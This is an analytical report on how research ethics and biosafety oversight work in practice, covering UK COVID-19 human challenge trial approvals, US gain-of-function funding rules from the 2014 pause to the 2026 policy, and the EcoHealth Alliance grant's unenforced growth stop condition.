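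The researchers gave the virus to 36 people aged 18 to 29. Two had developed antibodies between screening and receiving it, and 18 of the other 34 became infected. This met the target infection rate of 50% to 70%, so the researchers did not raise the dose. No volunteer had a serious adverse event, but 15 of the 18 infected volunteers lost some of their sense of smell or found it distorted, according to the final version of the paper, *Safety, tolerability and viral kinetics during SARS-CoV-2 human challenge in young adults*. Five still had problems with smell after six months. The Health Research Authority later wrote that all 36 finished the study healthy, which is accurate only if those five recovered during the remaining six months of follow-up.

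The trial was also too small to detect rare harms. Even if 15% of such infections caused serious illness, about one in 20 groups of 18 infected volunteers would have no serious cases. The evidence that the risk was much lower came from the millions of people who had caught COVID-19 in ordinary life.

### Approving the follow-on studies

The special committee also approved a second study, in Oxford, of people who had already had COVID-19. Jackson, Marshall and colleagues (2024) report in *Safety, tolerability, viral kinetics, and immune correlates of protection* that recruitment began in May 2021, while the first trial was still infecting volunteers. The committee therefore approved the second study before the first trial's full results were available, but the same safety board oversaw both.

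The Oxford team started with the dose from the first trial and raised it tenfold at each step, until the last group received 10,000 times as much. The safety board reviewed the data before every increase. None of the 36 volunteers developed a sustained infection, even at the highest dose. The team also loosened some terms during the trial. It began accepting vaccinated people once unvaccinated ones became hard to find, and stopped giving rescue treatment to people who tested positive but had only mild symptoms.

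A third study, using the Delta variant, had its own approval from 2022. Its protocol kept the same ethics reference number from version 5.1 (Imperial College London's *COVHIC002 Human Challenge Protocol*, 2023) to version 7.0 two months later. One approval can evidently cover many revisions, so how well it limits scope creep depends on which changes go back to the ethics committee.

Version 7.0, Imperial College London's *Development of a SARS-CoV-2 Delta variant human infection challenge model* (2023), requires researchers to stop infecting volunteers immediately if one is hospitalised with certain complications, such as breathing problems. The safety board and the lead investigators then decide whether to end the study or resume it, if necessary with a substantial amendment. The protocol allows no waivers. Its weakness is that the investigators, who want the study to continue, help decide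 whether to restart it.

The most recent UK study, of an Omicron variant, received approval on 7 July 2026, according to Imperial College London's *Ethical and safety considerations*. This time an existing ethics committee in Oxford made the decision. Imperial College London's *COVHIC003 Participant Information Sheet* (2026) allows up to 38 participants, who can be as old as 50. It lets infected volunteers leave after ten days if they are no longer infectious, compared with at least 14 days in 2021, and sets follow-up at six months instead of a year. There are good reasons for these easier terms, since the volunteers are all vaccinated and doctors know much more about the disease.

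CEPI's *Global consortium plans coordinated human challenge studies* describes the five-year programme of coronavirus challenge trials that includes the Omicron study. Although the programme has funding for several studies, the ethics approval covers only one. The first trial yielded useful data on rapid tests and on how long people stay infectious. But more than five years later, the vaccine studies that helped to justify it still lack a reliable way to infect people who already have immunity, and the team is looking for a dose that will infect vaccinated people.

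### Can consent justify the risk?

In 2015, the ethicist Charles Weijer and colleagues proposed that challenge trials should never expose volunteers to a potentially fatal disease unless doctors could cure it. COVID-19 had no cure, and Weijer at first saw this as a real obstacle, according to Western News' *Western scholar contributes to WHO human trial guidelines* (2020). He then joined the WHO group that wrote the eight criteria, which call for limiting and minimising risk but do not require a cure.

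Supporters of the COVID-19 trials argued that adults may accept a serious risk to help others, as living kidney donors do. The main objection is that people can only consent to a risk they understand, and in early 2021 nobody knew how often COVID-19 caused lasting harm. Imperial still tells volunteers in 2026 that it cannot predict all the long-term risks. Another worry is that payment may tempt people to overlook the danger. The Omicron study pays up to £3,935, according to the Jenner Institute's *COVHIC003* page, though this is for time and inconvenience, not risk.

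In practice, the ethics committee first decides whether the risk is low enough and the benefit large enough, and only then may researchers ask for consent. A volunteer's consent therefore cannot make an excessive risk acceptable. But there is no agreed numerical threshold for excessive risk. A broader judgement replaced Weijer's clear limit when a pandemic made the trials seem urgent. The UK committee admitted that it could not know whether the benefits would outweigh the risks.

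A joint workshop of WHO and the Health Research Authority later called the UK review a model of good practice. That judgment was not independent, because committee members and leading researchers from the first two trials helped write the workshop's report, *Ethics review of COVID-19* (Williams, Craig and colleagues, 2022). WHO expects researchers to propose more such trials, so it has since written *Key criteria for the ethical acceptability of controlled human infection studies*, which covers future emergencies in general.

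Vietnam is among the countries with no specific rules for challenge trials, according to *Balancing altruism, risk and ethics* (Kestelyn, 2026), a study of medical and public health students in Ho Chi Minh City. The students were more willing to take part if they could expect rescue treatment and long-term compensation for any harm, and if they trusted the regulators.

### Zika and the risk to other people

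A volunteer cannot consent on behalf of someone they might infect. This was a particular problem with Zika, which spreads through mosquitoes and sex. Most infections cause few or no symptoms, but about 1 in 5,000 leads to a nerve disorder similar to Guillain–Barré syndrome, according to *Zika Vaccine Development*. Guillain–Barré can cause paralysis. *When could human challenge trials be deployed to combat emerging infectious diseases?* explains that the greatest concern is that a pregnant woman can pass the virus to her fetus, which may develop severe brain damage.

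In December 2016, two US government research institutes asked a group of experts whether a Zika challenge trial could be ethical. *Demonstrating vaccine effectiveness during a waning epidemic* records two of their concerns. Zika was infecting many people in Latin America, so developers might still be able to test vaccines in ordinary field trials. The challenge virus might also spread beyond the volunteers. In its February 2017 report, the group judged the trial premature.

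By the end of that year, Zika had almost stopped circulating. Field trials need people to catch the disease naturally, so a challenge trial now looked much more useful. *Peculiarities of Zika Immunity and Vaccine Development* describes the trial that followed, which admitted only women aged 18 to 40 who were not pregnant or breastfeeding. Excluding men removed the risk of transmission through semen, where the virus can persist for months. Volunteers had to use contraception and stay in an inpatient unit while the virus was in their blood. The virus was no safer than in 2016, but there was no longer a good alternative, and the design better protected people outside the trial.

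COVID-19 was still spreading widely when the UK committee considered its trial, so the committee faced the same question about field studies. It accepted the applicants' argument that field studies would be slower and would expose more people to risk. The members thought the question was so important that they recommended adding it to the WHO criteria.

The COVID-19 researchers protected other people mainly through quarantine. Volunteers stayed in negative-pressure rooms, which help keep the virus inside. All 18 infected volunteers still had detectable virus after 14 days, so they had to stay up to five more days. The Omicron study also excludes anyone who lives with a clinically vulnerable person. Quarantine depends partly on cooperation, because volunteers can withdraw from the study at any time.

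### Ethics boards and low-risk research

Critics have also complained that ethics boards oversee too much research. In the 1970s, after scandals in medical research, the US government began requiring board review of federally funded research on people. Many universities extended the rules to almost every study involving people, including surveys and oral history. *Mission Creep in the IRB World* (Gunsalus et al., 2006) argued that boards had taken on more work than they could handle well and were focusing on paperwork at the expense of difficult ethical questions.

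Defenders of wide review reply that researchers are poor judges of the risks in their own projects. Someone can lose a job if their answers to a survey about drug use or crime leak, and nobody can tell that a study is low-risk without looking at it.

The US government partly accepted the complaint. Revised rules that took effect in 2019 exempted more surveys and harmless behavioural experiments, excluded oral history and journalism, and ended yearly re-review for many low-risk studies. But federal guidance still advises universities not to let researchers decide whether their own work is exempt.

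### Why approval has stayed with the protocol

UK ethics committees still approve each challenge trial protocol separately, whereas presidents came to approve nuclear tests a year at a time. One reason is that challenge trials are small and slow. Each volunteer needs screening, a private room, constant medical attention and months of follow-up, so a team can run only a few groups a year. A few weeks of ethics review adds little delay, so researchers have less to gain from a blanket approval than the weapons laboratories had.

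Harm is also relatively easy to detect. Most serious reactions would appear within days, in an identified person under 24-hour observation, whereas the scientists who ran nuclear tests could rarely connect a particular cancer with a particular explosion. Slow or subtle effects are harder to detect in challenge trials too, which is why *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study* followed the first UK volunteers for about a year.

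Halting a challenge trial prevents most of the remaining harm, because the next group never receives the virus and those already infected are in quarantine near a hospital. The trials also use strains that already exist in nature. Experiments that could make a virus more dangerous have a separate review process.

Finally, the sponsors need approval for later trials. Imperial has now led three UK trials with this virus. Its partner in the first, the company hVIVO, specialises in challenge studies, and the two had already infected more than 4,000 people with other respiratory viruses. They could lose future trials as well as the current one if they hid an injury or ignored a stop condition. Repeated applications can also make reviewers less strict, as they get to know the applicants and the method. Davies hoped that the special committee would review the follow-on studies faster than the first.

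## Gain-of-function research: case-by-case review of dangerous pathogen experiments

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new ability or strengthens one it already has. The term covers much of ordinary biology, and natural mutations often have the same effect. The controversy concerns the small share of experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade a vaccine. If such a pathogen escaped, it could start a pandemic, so most of the people at risk have never consented to the experiment.

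The US government controls this research mainly by choosing what to fund. No overarching federal law governs laboratory safety with enforceable penalties, although binding rules cover a list of especially dangerous pathogens (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, 2025). Permission therefore usually takes the form of a research grant with conditions attached, and each approval covers a project that may last several years.

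### Bird flu and the 2014 funding pause

In 2011, scientists announced that they had made a form of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between mammals. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, had paid for the work. H5N1 killed an estimated 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person. Critics feared an accident, and feared that the published results would help someone make the virus deliberately. According to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, researchers voluntarily paused their H5N1 work until January 2013, and the government issued new rules a month later.

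The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) summarizes the arguments for and against this research. Supporters say that viruses mutate anyway and that knowing which mutations to watch for helps governments prepare vaccines. They add that only this kind of experiment can prove that a wild virus could become able to cause a pandemic. Critics reply that computer models and work with weakened viruses could answer many of the same questions more safely.

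The evidence has not settled the argument. *High Risk Research* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the research had improved scientists' understanding of how pathogens infect people and spread, but found no broad agreement on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed knew of no illness or outbreak that had definitely resulted from such research. The eighth believed that it had caused COVID-19 "beyond a reasonable doubt". Reviewers therefore have to weigh uncertain benefits against an improbable but potentially enormous harm, and nobody keeps a complete record of laboratory accidents that would help them estimate its probability.

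In October 2014, after the H5N1 dispute and a series of unrelated safety lapses at government laboratories, the White House paused federal funding for experiments that scientists expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. NIH identified 21 affected projects, according to GAO. In 2016, a federal advisory board concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra review. It wanted the government to find ways to oversee that subset whoever funded it, but the review system that followed covered only federally funded research.

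### The 2017 framework and its four cases

In December 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, published the Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO) review framework. It applied to "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", which scientists had made more transmissible or more virulent and which would probably both spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death. The framework excluded disease surveillance, vaccine development and pathogens found in nature.

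A proposal first had to pass ordinary scientific review. The funding agency then decided whether the framework applied and, if so, referred the proposal to a panel of HHS officials. The panel used eight criteria, including whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method would work equally well, and whether the laboratory could respond quickly to an accident. It then advised the funding agency, which made the final decision and wrote any conditions into the grant.

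The panel reviewed four projects in all. ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, the record of the HHS office that coordinated the reviews, gives the results:

| Project | Referred | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne transmission of H7N9 bird flu | 2018 | Accepted with changes |
| Transmissibility of bird flu viruses in mammals | 2018 | Accepted with changes |
| A network of influenza research centres | 2019 | Enhancement work refused, other work funded |
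| A project that HHS has not described | 2024 | Enhancement work refused, nothing funded |

The two accepted projects had passed scientific review in 2013, before the pause. Their researchers spent the grant money on other work until NIH's National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) released funds for the experiments in 2019. In both cases, the panel had found no safer method that would work equally well. It recommended changes to reduce the risks and increase the benefits, and NIAID made them conditions of the grants. GAO checked both awards and found that their terms matched the panel's recommendations, including extra reporting.

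Other accounts of the four cases differ from the HHS record. Reason (2025) wrote that the panel had let almost all the projects proceed unmodified, but the HHS record shows that it asked for changes to two and rejected the enhancement work in the others. GAO reported in 2023 that the panel had found the influenza-centre project acceptable with more safeguards, but HHS now says that the panel found the enhancement work unacceptable as proposed. GAO and HHS agree that NIAID funded only the rest of the project.

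The panel was therefore stricter than its critics suggested, at least with the cases it received. A bigger problem was that it could not review a project unless someone referred it.

### How funders decided what the panel saw

Funding agencies had to refer any proposal that was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) criticised the framework for giving no standard for interpreting that phrase. One expert told GAO that it could mean either "more likely than not" or "certain". A project with a 20% chance of producing such a pathogen would escape review under either reading, although most people would consider that a very high risk.

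The funder was therefore referring its own proposals for review. Officials at HHS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) agreed that the definition left room for interpretation, while NIH officials considered it clear enough. NIAID had nevertheless written its own guidance telling staff to include doubtful cases. A programme officer looked for proposals that might qualify, and a committee then decided which to refer. These checks had some value, but they took place inside the institute that would fund the work.

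The number of projects the panel should have reviewed is hard to estimate. NIH told GAO that it supported roughly 200 to 300 projects a year involving a short list of the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. Most may not have needed the panel's review, since scientists can study a pathogen without enhancing it. NIAID's committee also let researchers change or remove the risky work instead of going to the panel, and HHS did not publish how many withdrew after a referral. Some researchers may have avoided review by giving up dangerous experiments, and others by merely describing them differently. In the best-known dispute, NIH reportedly concluded that a grant to EcoHealth Alliance for bat coronavirus research in Wuhan fell outside both the 2014 pause and the 2017 framework.

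Outsiders could not easily judge the panel's work either. HHS kept the panel members' names and qualifications secret, partly because staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research. It also did not explain how the panel applied its criteria. GAO recommended in 2023 that HHS define "reasonably anticipated" and publish more about the reviews. By December 2025, HHS had done neither. GAO added in 2026 that HHS agencies were already giving the White House information about risks and safeguards that they could share more widely. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendation to publish more, but promised to be open once a new policy was in place.

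The framework also did not apply to privately funded research. Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, estimated that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. White House officials could not tell GAO how much of that research involved enhancing dangerous pathogens. The binding rules on listed pathogens do apply to private laboratories, but a list can lag behind the science. In 2021, the CDC added certain laboratory-made coronaviruses to the list after an official at one institution voluntarily told the agency about planned research.

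### The 2024 policy and the 2025 suspension

In May 2024, the White House issued a broader policy, due to take effect a year later, that divided risky research into two categories. The first covered work with listed pathogens that someone could misuse, and the research institution and the funding agency would share oversight of it. The second covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential and added a review by the agency's parent department. This category was wider than the 2017 definition because it included experiments that might help a pathogen evade existing immunity. It also applied whatever pathogen the researchers started with, even a mild one.

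The rules were still narrower than an earlier proposal, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and longtime critic of government policy on this research, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that he would give the rules an A minus. He found them clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public would not receive detailed information about the risky projects. Reason pointed out that funding agencies would still have decided which experiments needed the stricter review.

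The policy never took effect. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to start, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. He also ordered a suspension of federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. NIH stopped accepting applications for such work two days later and suspended existing projects in June. NIH also required grant holders to review their own ongoing research, according to a notice quoted by the University of Maine.

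The suspension affected 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The replacement policy was due in early September 2025 but is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. A suspension is much quicker to impose than a system of case-by-case review, but it stops work whose benefits might have justified its risks.

### What the 2026 policy prohibits and what it reviews

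The new rules, which the United States Government (2026) titled *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, ban federal funding for some experiments and require outside review of others. The treatment of a project depends on its likely results, where it takes place and who pays for it:

| Type of research | Rule |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | No federal funding |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function research | Federal funding possible after outside review |
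| Research in countries of concern, or abroad by people or institutions of concern | No federal funding |
| Other research abroad | Federal funding possible if the laboratory's oversight meets US standards |
| Purely computational research, including the design of new pathogens | No ban, unless a country, institution or person of concern takes part |
| Privately funded gain-of-function research at an institution that also receives federal life-science money | The institution must monitor it and report it once a year |
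| The same research at any other institution | Voluntary oversight |

The first two categories use the same list of seven outcomes. The outcomes include making a biological agent more harmful or transmissible, weakening the protection vaccines give against it, making it resistant to treatment, changing which species it infects and re-creating an extinct agent. To qualify, the research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as enough hospital admissions to disrupt the health system.

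The policy separates the two categories by probability. Research is dangerous, and therefore banned, if it seeks one of these outcomes, achieves one or has a "substantial risk" of doing so. It is potentially dangerous if it "could potentially" produce one, which means that experts would expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". Outcomes that experts consider technically possible but highly unlikely do not count. This definition partly answers GAO's criticism of the 2017 wording. However, the policy gives no figures and does not define "substantial risk", so a researcher must still guess whether a reviewer would consider an experiment forbidden or only in need of review.

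The reviewers also have a different task from the P3CO panel, which could accept an enhancement experiment if its benefits justified the risks, as it did with the two bird flu projects. The new reviewers must make sure that a project does not count as dangerous gain-of-function research, and the safety plan must include any changes needed to keep the experiment out of that category. According to a footnote, though, reviewers should weigh a project's contribution to vaccines or treatments against its possible harm, so its benefits may help determine whether it falls under the ban.

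A single board for the whole federal government will conduct the reviews. It should give its recommendation within 90 days of receiving the documents, "to the extent practicable". The policy does not treat a missed deadline as approval, so if the board is late, the project has to wait for its money. Agency heads can request a faster review, normally within 30 days, for work that is critical to national security or that responds to a declared health or agricultural emergency. They can do so only if the potential benefits exceed the risks, so they have to judge this central question before the board does.

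The funding agencies set up the board, its members include government officials and the funder still makes the final decision, although the policy describes the board as an "independent third-party" body. Members must not have conflicts of interest. The board must provide their names and publish an annual report on its recommendations, which should make it more open than the P3CO panel. The Risky Research Review Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would go further by creating a board whose vote determined whether an agency could fund a project.

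### Declarations, audits and the duty to stop

The lead researcher must declare in writing whether a proposal meets either gain-of-function definition. An official at the research institution certifies the application under penalty of law. If the work might qualify, a committee of at least five experts at the institution helps assess its risks. The funding agency then checks the declarations for every proposal it is considering and must identify any mislabelled projects. The process still begins with self-referral, but more people can now overrule the applicant.

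The policy also allows the board to audit up to 25% of negative declarations, chosen at random, each year. In a negative declaration, a researcher states that a project does not need review. If the board audits 25%, its chance of selecting at least one of five wrong declarations is 1 − 0.75^5, or about 76%. If it audits 5%, the chance falls to about 23%. The policy sets no minimum rate, so the board could comply without auditing any.

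An audit only helps if the board has enough information to recognise a mistake. It may also come too late, because the policy does not require the board to finish an audit before the work begins, and researchers cannot unlearn the result of an experiment.

Once the board has reviewed a project and an agency has funded it, the institution's committee must check at least once a year that the researchers are following the safety plan. The funding agency must approve any changes to the plan. These rules should limit scope creep, but an experiment can produce an unexpected result in a day, and the next check may be months away.

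Researchers must be ready to stop an experiment at any point. If a reviewed project becomes riskier than expected, they should halt it and notify the institution and the funder, who decide whether it needs a new safety plan or another review. If any federally funded project might meet the definition of dangerous research, they must halt it immediately and report it within 24 hours. The deadline is clear, but researchers must first recognise the problem.

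Researchers who deliberately make a false declaration, or who fail to recognise and report dangerous research, can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-science grants for up to five years. Their institutions can face the same penalties, which gives universities a strong reason to supervise staff. But such severe penalties could also discourage researchers who have missed a warning sign from reporting it late.

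These penalties matter much less to companies that do not depend on federal money. The policy encourages these companies to adopt equivalent safeguards and warns that not doing so may affect their eligibility for future grants and contracts. It acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would require a new law. For now, a working group will consider how to regulate private research.

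### Does the policy catch too little or too much?

Critics argued that the earlier system reviewed too few experiments, because funders controlled referral and private laboratories were largely exempt. The new declarations and audits do more to address funders' control of referral than the exemption of private laboratories. In ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the government argues that it has replaced several complex and subjective policies with "a single, clear standard".

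Many scientists object that the new definitions are too broad. The 2017 framework covered only pathogens that could plausibly cause a pandemic. The 2026 policy has no such limit, so it can cover tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The paused projects also include antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen, according to 虎嗅网. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that critics of the 2025 order had already warned that vague wording could stop useful, low-risk studies.

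The American Society for Microbiology said that shutting down the broad categories of research in the new policy would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Its chief strategy officer would rather spend money on safer facilities and training. An infection-control consultant quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) asked what gap another oversight committee would fill. GAO's criticism of the referral process suggests one answer, but it does not explain why the ban needs to be so broad.

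The effect will depend heavily on how officials interpret the definitions. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, says the possibilities "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The requirement for significant negative consequences could exempt most tuberculosis research if reviewers take it seriously. But a cautious university may avoid such work because its researchers would face months of review and possibly a severe penalty for a mistake. The Congressional Research Service warned in 2025 that restrictions on federal funding could push researchers towards private laboratories or countries with weaker rules.

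NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to extend the agency's general laboratory safety rules from genetically engineered material to all biological hazards, while relaxing the rules for low-risk work. If low-risk work does get less review, biosafety committees could spend more time on dangerous experiments. Otherwise, they could become as overloaded as the ethics boards that reviewed surveys and oral history.

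The policy gave agencies until mid-October 2026 to establish the new board and until mid-November to issue guidance to research institutions. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspended projects cannot enter the new review process until both are in place.

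## The EcoHealth grant: a stop condition that was not enforced in time

In 2014, NIH's infectious-disease institute, NIAID, gave EcoHealth Alliance a five-year grant to study how coronaviruses might pass from bats to people. EcoHealth, a non-profit in New York, passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, which carried out experiments on modified viruses. NIAID decided that these experiments fell outside the 2014 funding pause and, later, outside the 2017 review framework. It relied instead on a stop condition, which required EcoHealth to halt work on any modified virus that grew more than ten times as much as the original and to report the result.

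NIH later concluded that a virus had crossed this limit. It found out in August 2021, at least two years after the experiment, from a progress report that was almost two years late. By then, NIH had suspended the grant for other reasons, so there was no experiment left to stop.

The Intercept, citing NIH and prominent scientists, reports that the viruses in these experiments were too genetically distant from the virus that causes COVID-19 to have been its source. The grant totaled about $3.7 million, of which nearly $600,000 went to the Wuhan institute.

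### How the condition changed

EcoHealth itself proposed the stop condition. In May 2016, NIAID staff read its latest progress report and suspected that the work fell under the funding pause. They gave EcoHealth 15 days to say whether it did, so the first judgment came from the organisation that would lose money if the pause applied.

EcoHealth replied that the chimeras it planned to make, viruses that combine genes from several coronaviruses, were very unlikely to cause disease. It promised to stop immediately and tell NIAID if a chimera grew faster than certain benchmarks or grew more efficiently in human airway cells. NIAID accepted in July that the pause did not apply, according to HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), an audit of three EcoHealth grants. NIAID then made the promise about the growth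 benchmarks a condition of the award but left out the test in human airway cells, which might have been a more direct warning of danger to people.

NIAID issued a new award notice for each year of the grant, and the condition kept changing. HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025) gives the wording:

| Award notice | Limit | What EcoHealth had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Growth more than "1 log" (tenfold) above the parent strain | Stop all experiments with the virus and send the data to NIAID and the Wuhan institute's biosafety committee |
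| May 2017 | None, because NIAID left the condition out by mistake | Nothing specified |
| June 2018 | Growth more than 1 log above wild-type strains | Notify NIAID immediately; further research on the virus might need HHS review |
| July 2019 | None, because NIAID decided that the 2017 framework did not cover the new work | Nothing specified |

HHS maintains that the condition applied from 2016 until the first five years of the grant ended in May 2019, despite the gap in 2017. But the 2018 notice weakened the original condition, which had required EcoHealth to stop work if a result exceeded the limit. From 2018, EcoHealth only had to notify NIAID, and the work would stop only if officials then acted. In June 2020, NIAID returned to the stricter approach, requiring EcoHealth to stop at once if certain results appeared under a new award for research in South-East Asia.

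NIH used a tenfold increase in growth as a signal to take a second look at the aims of the research and the safety measures, although such an increase does not prove that a virus is dangerous. NIH needed to hear about the increase promptly, but it never defined "immediately" or how EcoHealth should send the notice. The condition also did not specify how or when in an experiment the laboratory should measure growth.

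### The missing progress report

From June 2018 to May 2019, the fifth year of the grant, the Wuhan researchers took mice engineered to carry a human gene and infected them with several chimeras. One chimera unexpectedly made the mice sicker than a natural bat virus did. EcoHealth's report for that year described higher death rates with some chimeras, and NIH read it as also showing a more than tenfold increase in viral activity.

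The report was due by the end of September 2019. On 24 July, NIAID issued the notice renewing the grant for another five years. EcoHealth started a draft of the report in NIH's online system that day but did not submit it. HHS policy required NIH to follow up within 30 days of the deadline. The inspector general found no evidence that NIH asked for the report until 23 July 2021. EcoHealth submitted it 11 days later.

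During 2020, NIH terminated, reinstated and suspended the grant, and it wrote to EcoHealth several times asking for documents about the Wuhan institute. Yet it apparently overlooked the overdue report that contained the result. NIAID had also renewed the grant before the report was due, so EcoHealth did not need to submit it to get more funding.

EcoHealth, however, said it had uploaded the report in July 2019, that the renewal had then locked it out of the system, and that NIH did not return its calls. The inspector general found no evidence of a full upload or of any message about technical problems. NIH later analysed its system logs and concluded that EcoHealth had never been locked out and had used the system on 72 days over the two years.

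In an October 2021 email, EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, wrote that his team had prepared the report but assumed it no longer had to file it once NIAID renewed the grant. This undermines the lockout explanation but is consistent with EcoHealth's other argument, that NIH's silence suggested nothing was missing.

### EcoHealth's defence

EcoHealth denied breaking the condition. It pointed out that NIH had never set a time limit for notification and argued that the award notice did not say "immediately notify". The 2016 notice did not say "immediately", but the 2018 notice did. The inspector general agreed that NIH had given too little guidance, but also agreed with NIH that an annual progress report is not an immediate notification.

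EcoHealth also said, in its reply to the inspector general, that it had already reported the work. It said the experiment in the late report was the same one it had described in the previous year's report. It had emailed that earlier report to NIH in April 2018 and held a call with NIH in July, and NIH had raised no concern. If this is true, NIH had the data for more than three years without noticing a problem. The experiment would also have taken place when, because of NIAID's mistake in 2017, the award notice in force had no growth condition.

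NIH staff compared the two reports and concluded that they more likely than not described different experiments. The inspector general did not judge the science. According to HHS, Democratic staff on a House subcommittee found that both reports arguably showed growth above the limit. EcoHealth's claim, even if true, would therefore not necessarily clear it.

EcoHealth also objected that NIH had misread the data. Virologists normally measure viral growth by counting infectious viruses, but the Wuhan laboratory had counted copies of viral genetic material, which can also come from dead or incomplete viruses. The chimeras had higher counts only early in the experiment, with no clear difference by the end. The experiment used few mice, and nobody repeated it.

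These scientific points are reasonable, and they show a serious flaw in the condition. EcoHealth acknowledged that the laboratory had not measured infectious virus in the experiments it reported. If EcoHealth's definition of growth is correct, nobody could have known whether a chimera had crossed the limit.

### The laboratory notebooks

The original laboratory records could have shown whether the two reports described the same experiment. NIH requested them in November 2021 and again in January 2022, but EcoHealth did not have copies. It forwarded the requests to Wuhan and received no answer. Daszak had asked his collaborator there, Shi Zhengli, who assured him that the experiments were the same, but NIH would not accept her word in place of the records.

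EcoHealth argued that NIH had made it almost impossible to get the notebooks. NIH had ordered it to stop funding the Wuhan institute 18 months before asking for them, and political tension between the United States and China had since cut off communication between the scientists. Before the pandemic, EcoHealth staff had met their Wuhan colleagues at least 20 times and visited every year. They could have collected the records much more easily then, but the grant did not require them to do so routinely.

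Officials disagreed about whether EcoHealth had a contractual right to the records. NIH (2022) said in a letter to EcoHealth that the organization's agreements with subcontractors lacked the required clause on access. The inspector general found that the agreements did allow EcoHealth to examine and audit records. In either case, EcoHealth had little power to make a Chinese government laboratory comply once the money had stopped.

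Missing records also became an issue on the funder's side. In August 2026, David Morens, a former senior adviser at NIAID, pleaded guilty to conspiracy in a case about concealed federal records on coronavirus research, according to NPR's *Former Fauci adviser Dr. David Morens pleads guilty to concealing COVID-related records* (2026).

### Sanctions that came years later

NIH first acted against the grant in April 2020, for reasons unrelated to the growth condition. While reviewing allegations about the Wuhan institute and the pandemic, it told EcoHealth to stop paying the institute. Five days later, it terminated the whole grant "for convenience", a reason federal rules do not recognise, and failed to tell EcoHealth how to appeal. It withdrew the termination in July but suspended the grant over safety concerns at the Wuhan institute. In June and September 2020, it gave EcoHealth two new awards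 for virus research in South-East Asia and Bangladesh.

NIH imposed its first penalties for poor reporting in January 2022. It required EcoHealth to submit progress and financial reports twice a year on its two active awards and to write a plan for correcting its failures. NIH permanently ended the Wuhan institute's part of the original grant in August, after failing to obtain the notebooks. HHS suspended the institute from federal funding in July 2023 and barred it for ten years that September, after it did not respond to the charges.

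EcoHealth remained eligible for federal money until HHS suspended it on 15 May 2024, when it still had three active NIH grants to study new or dangerous viruses. HHS's *Notice of Debarment of EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2025), dated 17 January, barred it until 14 May 2029, five years from the suspension. HHS also barred Daszak for five years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Group Involved in Wuhan Virus Studies Debarred by US Health Dept* (2025).

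HHS's reasons included EcoHealth's failure to report the growth immediately, its late progress report, its claim about the lockout and its weak efforts to obtain the notebooks. EcoHealth had dismissed Daszak on 6 January 2025. It also promised to give up research on recombinant viruses, which include chimeras, and to accept an independent monitor. The HHS official who made the decision wrote that the changes "came too late" to be believable.

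The sanctions also came late. HHS suspended EcoHealth almost three years after NIH received the late report and almost five years after the fifth year of the grant ended. The delay gave EcoHealth time to respond. Excluding it from funding could still protect future grants but could not make the original experiments safer.

### Why the condition failed

The Wuhan laboratory ran the experiment and measured the result. EcoHealth then decided what the result meant and whether to tell NIH. Both had an interest in continuing the work, and reporting growth above the limit could have interrupted it. Even honest researchers in this position may interpret an ambiguous result in their own favour, and the definition of growth was vague enough to allow this.

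NIH could not check the result itself. Federal rules made EcoHealth responsible for supervising its subcontractor, the Wuhan institute, with which NIH had no direct relationship. If NIH received no warning, it could not tell whether every virus had stayed below the limit or one had crossed it and gone unreported. The annual progress report was meant to give NIH a second chance to find out, but it also depended on EcoHealth.

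The Oxford COVID-19 challenge trial avoided much of this problem because an independent safety board saw the data before each increase in dose. NIAID could similarly have required growth data for each new chimera before the researchers did further work with it. It could also have withheld the next payment until EcoHealth submitted its progress report, so that a missing report would have stopped the work automatically.

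Closer supervision would have cost money, and NIH could not have applied it to every laboratory, since it awards more than $30 billion in research grants a year. But NIAID had already judged this grant risky enough to need a special condition, and checking whether one report had arrived would have taken very little effort.

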